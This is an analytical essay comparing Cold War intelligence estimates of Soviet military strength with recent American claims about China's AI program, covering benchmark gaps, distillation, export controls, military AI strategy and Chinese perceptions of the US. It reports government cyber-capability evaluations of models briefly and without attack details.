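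By 1973 the Soviet Union had more launchers and bombers than the United States, whose total had stopped growing in 1967. A 1983 American intelligence memorandum attributed this to "US unilateral restraint". In fact, the United States had turned to putting several warheads on each missile, which let it hit many more targets without building more launchers. The Soviet Union deployed its first missiles of this kind in 1975, five years after the United States. In 1980 the United States still had 9,200 warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000.

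A count of launchers recorded the Soviet build-up but missed the American one. A count of warheads also leaves out which weapons would survive a surprise attack. Some of the alarm in the 1970s was that more accurate Soviet weapons might destroy American land-based missiles in their silos.

After tests in 1977 and 1978, intelligence estimators overestimated the accuracy of two Soviet missiles, so they predicted that American silos would be vulnerable by 1980 or 1981. They later moved the date to the early 1990s. This was mainly an error about Soviet technology. But people who feared that vulnerable silos would leave the United States unable to deter an attack also gave too little weight to American submarines and bombers, as the estimators had pointed out in 1973.

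In the 1970s and early 1980s, officials often publicly compared Soviet forces with American forces alone, although NATO's other members would also fight in any European war. CIA analysts and some members of Congress asked for a comparison of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Garthoff says that officials who wanted to emphasise the Soviet threat did not want to make it look smaller by counting America's allies. Military intelligence chiefs objected to using National Intelligence Estimates to assess how American and Soviet forces would perform against each other.

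In 1981 the Pentagon first published *Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated booklet that became annual in 1983. Garthoff criticises it for describing a massive Soviet build-up without adequately covering the American and NATO forces that opposed it. The Pentagon selected and embellished real intelligence to win support for its own build-up. This was threat inflation, whereas the estimators who had misunderstood Soviet air defences made an honest mistake.

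Officials also warned of a "spending gap", citing estimates that Soviet military spending was growing by 4% to 5% a year. In 1982 CIA analysts found that it had grown by only about 2% a year since 1976, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown. When the CIA gave Congress the new figures in 1983, Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, stopped mentioning the spending gap.

### The war scare in Moscow

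In December 1980, the heads of American military intelligence wrote that Soviet leaders were confident the nuclear balance had shifted in their favour. The following year, Soviet intelligence went on exceptional alert for signs that the United States and NATO were preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The alert continued through much of the decade, and alarm peaked in late 1983.

Soviet assessments were one-sided too. Garthoff writes that the limited evidence available suggests they considerably exaggerated Western strength and hostility, and that Soviet intelligence always assumed the other side would start a war. Weapons that one side thought it needed could support the other's fears. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its older missiles facing Europe with the more capable SS-20. NATO responded in 1979 by deciding to station new American missiles in Western Europe, and the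 first arrived in late 1983. A Soviet analyst who left the SS-20 out of the analysis could easily have mistaken that response for preparation to attack.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode in 1990. Its members concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger", and that American estimates in 1984 had dismissed Soviet fears too confidently. They noted that most analysts had described Able Archer as just a command exercise, and therefore clearly no threat, even though American aircraft had practised with dummy warheads.

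American analysts had poor access to Soviet leaders' thinking, but they could have found out what their own forces had done. A careful account of the exercise would have shown why it might frighten someone in Moscow, but not how frightened anyone was, since a government may watch for an attack it considers unlikely. Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war.

### Missing the Soviet retreat

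After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, American estimators were slow to see that Soviet aims could change. In a November 1987 estimate, they assumed that the Soviet Union would keep its "superpower ambitions" whether or not Gorbachev's reforms succeeded. They thought that even the most radical reformers would not accept an inferior military position.

Some CIA analysts had been reading the debates among Soviet officers and civilians more closely, and in June 1988 they saw "a good chance" that Gorbachev would cut forces without waiting for an agreement. In a joint estimate that November, the agencies dismissed the possibility of anything more than gestures. On 1 December they reported no clear sign that new ideas about security were taking hold.

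Less than a week later, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 people and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. These moves would remove much of its ability to attack the West. In February 1989 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency still thought the new Soviet doctrine was meant mainly to weaken support for modernising NATO's forces.

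## How have American claims about China's AI program held up?

American officials and executives have made four main claims about Chinese AI: that China is racing to build human-level or superhuman AI, that it is about to overtake the United States, that it is far behind, and that its military leads in using AI. Some of these are easier to check than the Cold War forecasts were, because many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and test within days. China's aims and its military's use of AI are much harder to observe.

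### A race to human-level AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI as the first of its 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. In the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist objected that the commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence".

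According to a New Yorker story cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just "a sales pitch".

Chinese policy documents give little support to the claim that China is racing to build AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and ease the problems of an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 cautiously mentions exploring paths to "general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose" AI, so American readers may see more ambition in it than was intended.

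A government could leave a secret AI program out of its published plans, but hiding the computing power would be harder. Transformer notes that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would need. The absence of such a move is better evidence than a phrase missing from a plan, although a government could start gathering chips later. CIA analysts checked the missile gap in a similar way, by looking for the construction workers that 500 Soviet missiles would have required. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes, with similar caution, that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

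Chinese companies have been more open, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer replies that they invest far less than Western laboratories. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Chinese laboratories have come within months of the best American models on small budgets, so low spending doesn't show that they lack ambition. Private companies also lead the American effort to build AGI, so an analyst who counts their goals as evidence that America is racing should count DeepSeek's as evidence that China is.

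Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to it and thinks a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that relying entirely on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to constraints on the industry and to government policy. American export controls are one of those constraints, so American policy may partly explain why China isn't pursuing AGI the way the United States is.

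### About to overtake

The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the leading American models in one set of coding tests. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, went further in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

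Other figures were consistent with this. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, which estimated that Chinese models trailed US models in performance by 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year.

A week after Kimi K3 came out, the British and American governments' AI testing centres published a less flattering assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another, models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, in 20 cases on average,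 while Kimi K3 did so in none.

These results were preliminary and came from a small set of tests, but they show why one coding ranking couldn't support the claim that China had erased the American lead.

American companies then released a series of new models while Chinese ones attracted little attention. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (She Zongming, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, describes people asking whether Chinese models were finished. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index, against 58 for the best American model (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By 4 December the gap on that index was 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*).

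In July an analyst might have expected China to take the lead within months, and then in September expected it to drop out of contention, but neither happened.

The measured gap between open-weight and proprietary models depends heavily on the day it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available proprietary model to match its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The measured gap is unusually small just after a big Chinese release, which is also when newspapers are most likely to write about it.

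The longer trend favours China. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind American models, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. But the lag might not shrink to zero, especially if Chinese laboratories are partly learning from American models.

Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of "distilling" a model made by the American company Anthropic, according to The Decoder. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A lab that relied on it could follow the leader closely, but would have nothing to copy once it caught up. Because its progress would depend on American progress, an analyst who extrapolated from Chinese releases alone could easily misjudge what would happen if American labs slowed down or blocked the copying.

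Moonshot says Kimi K3's gains came from its own design. She Zongming adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies tightened their defences against distillation. That improvement counts against the claim that Chinese progress comes entirely from copying, but it doesn't show how much copying helped earlier models.

### Far behind

Other American officials have drawn the opposite conclusion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." According to NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Lutnick credited President Trump's AI Action Plan for the evaluation.

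This kind of confidence had already proved misplaced once, when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, and its strength surprised many Americans. Measurements of the gap help explain the surprise. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculates that open models' lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. R1 came out the next month and was only 130 days behind by Raschka's count. The two calculations use different indexes, so the drop may be partly an artefact. But an analyst who in December expected China to stay ten months behind would have been wrong within weeks.

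People who concluded from R1 that China was about to take the lead were wrong too. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1, so it must have widened afterwards. In November 2025 CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model yet, though still behind the leading American ones. The agency also saw "growing depth" in the Chinese industry because more companies were building strong models.

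When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the following April, it put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. The government's earlier claim about cost no longer held. V4 Pro was cheaper than the most cost-competitive comparable American model on five of seven tests, by as much as 53%, though it was up to 41% more expensive on the other two.

Whether eight months counts as "far behind" depends on what the estimate is for. A gap that long could matter greatly to a company competing for customers who want the best model, but it might matter little to an army, which could take longer than that to put any model into service.

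### One model, two gaps

DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows how much the choice of tests matters. DeepSeek's own results put the model about two months behind the leading American models, and yaroslavvb's calculation gives 2.2 months, but CAISI's figure is four times as large.

CAISI used a method from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions, to estimate the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together. Every 200 points on its scale triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times the odds. If DeepSeek's model would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

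The two models were nearly level on some tests and far apart on others:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
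| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

An assessor would call the race close using only the first three tests, but would see a commanding American lead using only the last three. One reason is that both models scored close to the maximum on the mathematics test, which left little room for a gap.

Another possible reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. CAISI kept PortBench private and used a non-public version of ARC-AGI-2. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern more widely, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results, so it is harder to dismiss its figure by saying that a government agency picked the tests that favored American companies.

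CAISI compares trends fitted to many models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that such trends hide sudden breaks and so might underrate a model like Kimi K3. Raschka instead matches individual models, which picks up a breakthrough immediately but makes the estimated gap jump with every release.

Other measurements from 2026 differ just as much. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that recent open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Trailing models can still do harm. According to an October report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model GLM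 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. That same month, the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record-low performance gap.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
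| *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, June 2026 | Chinese and American models, overall ranking | 6% |
| AISI, 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| yaroslavvb, 2026 | Best open model and closed models, general ability | 3.4 months |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Chinese and American models, performance | About 3% |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best open model and closed models, general ability | 93 days |
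| EconoTimes, 4 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and top closed models, general ability | 11–12 points |

When all the leading models score above 90% on a test, a model can be many months behind and still score only 3% lower. A headline gap of 3% is therefore consistent with an estimated lag of eight months, though it will leave a reader with a very different impression.

Most of these comparisons also cover only models the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American companies are holding back stronger models than Chinese companies are, the real gap is larger than the table shows.

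Things could still change quickly. In a November article in Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures.

### Computing power and spread of use

The United States is much further ahead in computing power than in model performance, with nearly twice China's data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. It is less clear which country leads in AI adoption. The US intelligence agencies' 2026 public assessment describes China as driving adoption "at scale" at home and abroad, while the Commerce Department found that DeepSeek lagged in adoption. Both judgments can be right, because Chinese factories and offices can adopt AI quickly even if few people abroad use DeepSeek's models.

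Who is winning depends on how the race is defined, and some American officials define it by whose technology the world uses. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, described winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." By that standard, a free Chinese model that is three months behind could still help China win if enough foreign companies chose to build on it. At the same time, an official who cared only about reaching AGI first could correctly say that America was winning.

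### Ahead in military AI

Claims about China's military AI often rest on spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, and that the country that brought new technology into warfare fastest would win. If he meant all AI spending, his claim is hard to reconcile with later figures that put American private investment at 23 times China's. He may have meant government or military spending, which those figures don't cover, but higher spending wouldn't show that China's military AI was better.

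No public test compares the American and Chinese militaries' AI systems. The closest evidence comes from cyber testing, since hacking has military uses, and the best American models are clearly stronger than Kimi K3 in those tests. But this is little evidence of what the Chinese military's hackers can do, since they have their own skills and tools. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, so a model well behind the frontier can be dangerous, although the simulated network had no defenders, which made the task easier than a real attack.

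Bresnick found doubts among Chinese experts about China's military AI, which make a general Chinese lead less likely. China could still be ahead in a particular use, such as a type of drone, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it is.

### Do the official documents look at America?

The *Annual Threat Assessment* of the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) makes more modest claims about Chinese AI than many politicians and executives do. It calls China "the most capable competitor" and predicts that China will try to replace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. Its AI section doesn't mention AGI, and neither that section nor the one on China says whether Chinese military AI is ahead. The agencies may have classified conclusions on both subjects.

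The assessment is also less one-sided than its purpose suggests. Congress requires the agencies to report on threats to the United States, yet they write that America's leading position in AI "is driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems of their own." This treats part of China's effort as a reaction to America's lead, whereas American estimators seldom treated Soviet efforts as reactions during the Cold War.

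The agencies say more about rivals' reactions when they discuss other weapons. They warn that improvements to American satellites will pose a "security dilemma" for competitors and probably encourage them to develop new weapons. They also judge that Chinese officials probably fear Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, because it could make Washington more willing to use force against China in a crisis. In the AI section, they say that American leadership spurs rivals on, but not which American policies matter most or how the Pentagon's use of AI might look to Beijing.

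The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the assessment plays down cyber risks and China's strategy towards Taiwan. This criticism isn't mainly about AI, but it is a reminder that an assessment can consider a rival's fears and still miss the rival's plans.

The 2024 commission also looked at both countries and judged them "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. But a comparison of current strength doesn't show what China would do if Congress took the commission's advice. If Mateusz's warning about large American projects is right, following that advice could provoke the Chinese state program that the evidence so far doesn't show.

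The 2025 AI Action Plan depends on a threat assessment, though it isn't one itself. It opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer, it then calls for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government, especially for the Defense Department. The plan presents these American actions as responses to the race, not as a possible cause of it.

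### The race as an argument against regulation

American technology companies began citing competition with China to oppose regulation well before chatbots became popular. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models before release. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."

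The campaigns grew over the next year. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race, and its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million. It opposes policies it believes would help China gain "global AI superiority".

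In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI also used the race with China to support each of its many proposals, including one to relax copyright limits on training data, and mentioned China more than 30 times. When DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks cited it to defend Trump's decision to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, which he said had "hamstrung" American companies without any consideration of whether China would do the same.

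The argument that regulation would let China take the lead could be right in some cases. If the American lead is about three months, a rule that delayed every American release by three months could erase it, provided that Chinese laboratories kept progressing at the same speed. A rule that required companies to publish their safety plans would probably cause a much shorter delay. Anyone who opposes a rule because China might take the lead therefore needs to estimate how long the rule would delay American companies, how large their lead is and how much Chinese progress depends on theirs.

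The political setting made such arguments especially useful. In introducing an interview with two members of the commission, Axios (2025) noted that both parties broadly wanted to outcompete China, while Congress and the Trump administration planned little regulation of AI. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, called it an "open secret" in Washington that people could get almost anything done by attaching the word China to it.

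### Inflation or honest error?

Some of these claims look like threat inflation. Altman asked for money while warning of a Chinese project that nobody has since shown to exist. Wang's company won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and the day after Trump's inauguration Wang ran a full-page newspaper ad that read "America Must Win the AI War." Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the free world's survival depended on beating China to advanced AI, and soon after started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

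None of this proves they disbelieved what they said. Aschenbrenner, for example, may have invested based on his forecast because he believed it. A claim also isn't false just because the speaker benefits from it. In the missile gap debate, the US Army and Navy had a financial interest in low estimates, and their estimates were the closest to the truth.

Companies with different interests have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on chip exports to keep China from building powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies accept that there is a race. Their disagreement depends on how China would respond to losing access to American chips, so evidence that China is competing hard can't settle it.

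People can also understate a rival out of self-interest. Lutnick's announcement that American AI "dominates," for example, made the administration look successful. Claims about Chinese AI have erred in both directions, as one would expect if officials were often uncertain and surprised. A campaign to exaggerate the threat would not have produced the complacency that preceded R1.

Some of the honest error probably comes from mirror-imaging. Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley believe that whoever builds AGI first will gain lasting dominance, and assume Chinese leaders think so too. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, says the Chinese Communist Party is more practical and asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. If he is right, American officials could mistake an economic program for a race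 to AGI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied the technology industry's role in promoting the race, calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. That description fits the supposed Chinese state project much better than the competition between companies, which is real and close. His critique also has an indirect link to an AI company, because one of his co-authors edits Transformer, which discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

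Deliberate exaggeration and honest mistakes can also reinforce each other. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and filled with industry insiders, warned that China's progress should concern all Americans. It recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, and at least one person who had worked for the commission later helped to shape the Biden administration's export controls. If some of the insiders had overstated the threat, an official who read the commission's warnings could repeat the error in good faith, and a company seeking money could then cite that official.

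## What does the American AI program look like from China?

American intelligence agencies now write that the American lead in AI drives other countries to develop their own AI, but they don't describe how the American program looks to those countries. Their reports on China usually cover its aims, funding, computing power, government ties to companies, military plans and measures against the United States. A Chinese analyst could describe the United States under the same headings, mostly from published American documents.

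### The American posture under the usual headings

An analyst in Beijing would probably begin with *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. In its preamble, quoted by Computer Weekly, President Trump calls it a national security imperative to maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan also describes the United States as already ahead in data centre construction, computing hardware and models. China's 2017 goal of leading the world by 2030 alarmed many Americans, and Trump's wording goes further. But much of the American plan is about science, manufacturing and training for workers. A Chinese analyst who quoted only the preamble would exaggerate the threat, as would an American who quoted only the 2030 goal.

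Private companies supply most of the money. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the capital spending plans that four of them gave investors for 2026:

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
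| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total is nearly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). They may not be able to keep spending at this rate. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell in a year from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion. Microsoft trimmed its plan because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. A Chinese analyst who counted only the announcements would miss these problems, just as American analysts miss failed Chinese projects.

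The gap in chips looks even larger. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share had been shrinking, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. But China's data centres had more than half the electrical capacity of America's at that time. The two measures probably differ so much because many data centres run ordinary servers, not AI chips. The ownership figures also don't show who uses the chips, since a laboratory can rent computing power, as OpenAI does.

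American officials often treat close ties between Chinese companies and the state as a reason for suspicion. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai describes similar ties in the United States in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn. Cai says the US government depends on companies for models, chips, cloud services and skilled staff, while the companies need its building permits, research money, contracts and export licences.

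The American armed forces want these ties to be closer. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, published an AI strategy in January that relies on the "hundreds of billions" companies are investing. It expects suppliers to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. The secretary of war also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services and to avoid models whose makers restrict lawful military use. Under such a contract, a company that forbids customers to use its model in autonomous weapons could not hold the Pentagon to that rule. If Beijing imposed the same terms on Chinese companies, American analysts would probably cite them as proof that the companies serve the army.

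The rest of the strategy could easily alarm a foreign reader. Its stated aim is an "AI-first" fighting force. One project is to develop AI agents, programs that do tasks on their own, for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The secretary wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI doesn't do quite what people intend. The U.S. Navy has since adopted its own strategy for an "AI-first" fleet.

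The secretary describes the United States as already ahead in military AI and still wants to go faster. A Chinese analyst might see in that a determined rival that would race no matter what China did, but it would fit equally well with a government that feared losing its lead. The strategy doesn't name China or discuss how any adversary might respond to it. It is also a set of orders, so it shows what the Pentagon wants rather than what its forces can do.

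Cai sees American measures against China as steadily expanding. The first Trump administration targeted particular companies, such as Huawei. The Biden administration restricted the chips, memory and manufacturing equipment that China needs to build the best models. Biden's officials called this approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, but the range of controlled technologies kept growing. The second Trump administration also wants other countries to adopt American AI, and its Action Plan calls for closing loopholes in export controls and countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

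At least one leading laboratory has pushed in the same direction. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, describes a May 2026 paper in which Anthropic imagined two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has a commanding lead, while in the other China is neck and neck and "authoritarian AI leadership" results. Anthropic recommended doing more to keep restricted chips from Chinese laboratories. ChinAI considers the argument dogma that ignores contrary evidence. A reader in Beijing may care less about the argument's quality than about the fact that an American company and its government want the same restrictions.

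### Models that stay inside the laboratories

An outsider can't see every American model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, as Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). In *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models, It’s About Compute*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, a speaker describes a larger role for the government, saying that the Trump administration reversed its policy after Mythos and suppressed a model's release for safety reasons.

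Comparisons of public models, including those that put China about three months behind, leave out models that companies are using internally but have not released. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one released three months earlier. If the American company used its model internally for four months before release, and the Chinese company used its own for one month, the Chinese company reached that level six months after the American one (3 + 4 − 1).

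A Chinese analyst who trusted the public comparison would think China was closer to catching up than it was. One who assumed that American labs were hiding something far stronger would be making a worst-case estimate. Neither could easily check, because the evidence is inside private companies.

### What Chinese military writers saw

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University in Britain, examines how Chinese specialists wrote about military AI up to 2022. The researchers searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. They found 140, published from 1988 onwards, mainly by military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. They reviewed each article and used software to count how often words appeared and identify which words stood next to "USA".

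Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, and its name appeared more often than those of all other countries combined. In the earliest article, Qian Xiaojiang described American software for supporting commanders' decisions and urged China to "have some sense of urgency". Few Chinese specialists took up the subject until 2015 and 2016, when interest grew quickly.

American officials saw the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy as a way to regain a military edge, but Wang Li, of a Chinese defence electronics company, wrote that it was meant to widen the gap with potential opponents. Wang warned that "being backward means being under the control of others."

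Another reason was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat top players at the board game Go. The most cited article in the sample explains how AlphaGo works and what similar technology could do for military command. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, argued elsewhere that China could gradually catch up in conventional equipment and information systems. But with AI, he argued, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might come first.

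Google DeepMind built AlphaGo to play a game, so an American listing his country's military AI programs would have had no reason to include it. But he would have needed to include it to describe the American posture as China saw it. Even an analyst who takes care to include their own side can misjudge how it looks to the other side in this way.

The study concludes that Chinese writers admired American AI and mostly wanted to catch up with it, not overtake it. Some thought China also trailed Israel and Russia in using military AI in practice. At the time, prominent Americans were warning that China had won the AI race or soon would. In later work for CSET, Bresnick found that Chinese experts had similar doubts about China's own forces.

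One limit of the method is that people who write articles about "intelligent" warfare tend to think it matters. Li Hao and Du Yanbo were among the few to warn that adopting AI in haste could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Word counts also measure what writers paid attention to, not what caused Chinese policy. Chinese officers might study the strongest foreign army closely even if they had decided to build AI weapons regardless of what it did.

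The sample also ends before DeepSeek and Moonshot narrowed the gap in public models, so Chinese officers may feel more confident now, and that could affect policy. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese AI policy since 2017 has moved in cycles between control and growth, depending partly on how China's leaders see their country's relative strength in technology.

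### What Chinese scholars say now

One source of newer views is *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, commission research from the centre. It published the essays in English a month after the Chinese and American presidents agreed to start official talks on AI. The essays are good evidence of what an institution close to the government wants Americans to read, but weaker evidence of what Chinese officials privately believe.

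In the collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University writes that each side sees the other's new military systems as a reason to spend more, and fears that they could "win the race but lose security". Qi doesn't think "security dilemma" fully describes the problem, because both countries hope new technology will change things in their favour, not just preserve what they have. This is a notable concession from a Chinese scholar, since it means that China isn't merely reacting.

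Qi also fears that AI could expose the weaker side's nuclear forces, which might tempt that side to use them before losing them. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so a Chinese reader would readily see China as the weaker side.

Qi also credits the United States with restraint, citing a Pentagon directive that requires human judgment over the use of force and senior review of certain autonomous weapons. But the January strategy requires officials to bring existing AI policy into line with its demand for speed, so foreign analysts can't be sure how much of that restraint will last.

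Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, another contributor, argues that the United States began preparing for AGI in 2016 and has since concentrated its resources on ever-stronger models, while China prefers to spread AI through its economy. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, reports a similar view from a Chinese expert, who said at a meeting in Tokyo that some large Chinese companies are pursuing AGI but that the idea doesn't drive Communist Party policy.

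Lu's history makes the policies of very different presidents look like parts of one plan. Cai's account is more convincing on this point. In the interview with Guancha.cn, Cai notes that large models did not yet exist when Trump launched an AI initiative in 2019, and that the initiative was not aimed specifically at China. American analysts can make Lu's mistake when they treat every Chinese AI policy since 2017 as a step in a single strategy.

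Cai also details the disagreements among Americans. Republicans fear that early regulation will give China the lead, while Democrats fear a public backlash if there is too little regulation. But Cai finds that almost everyone, including the companies that disagree about chip exports, accepts that China is the main competitor and argues only over how to compete and how much to give up to do so.

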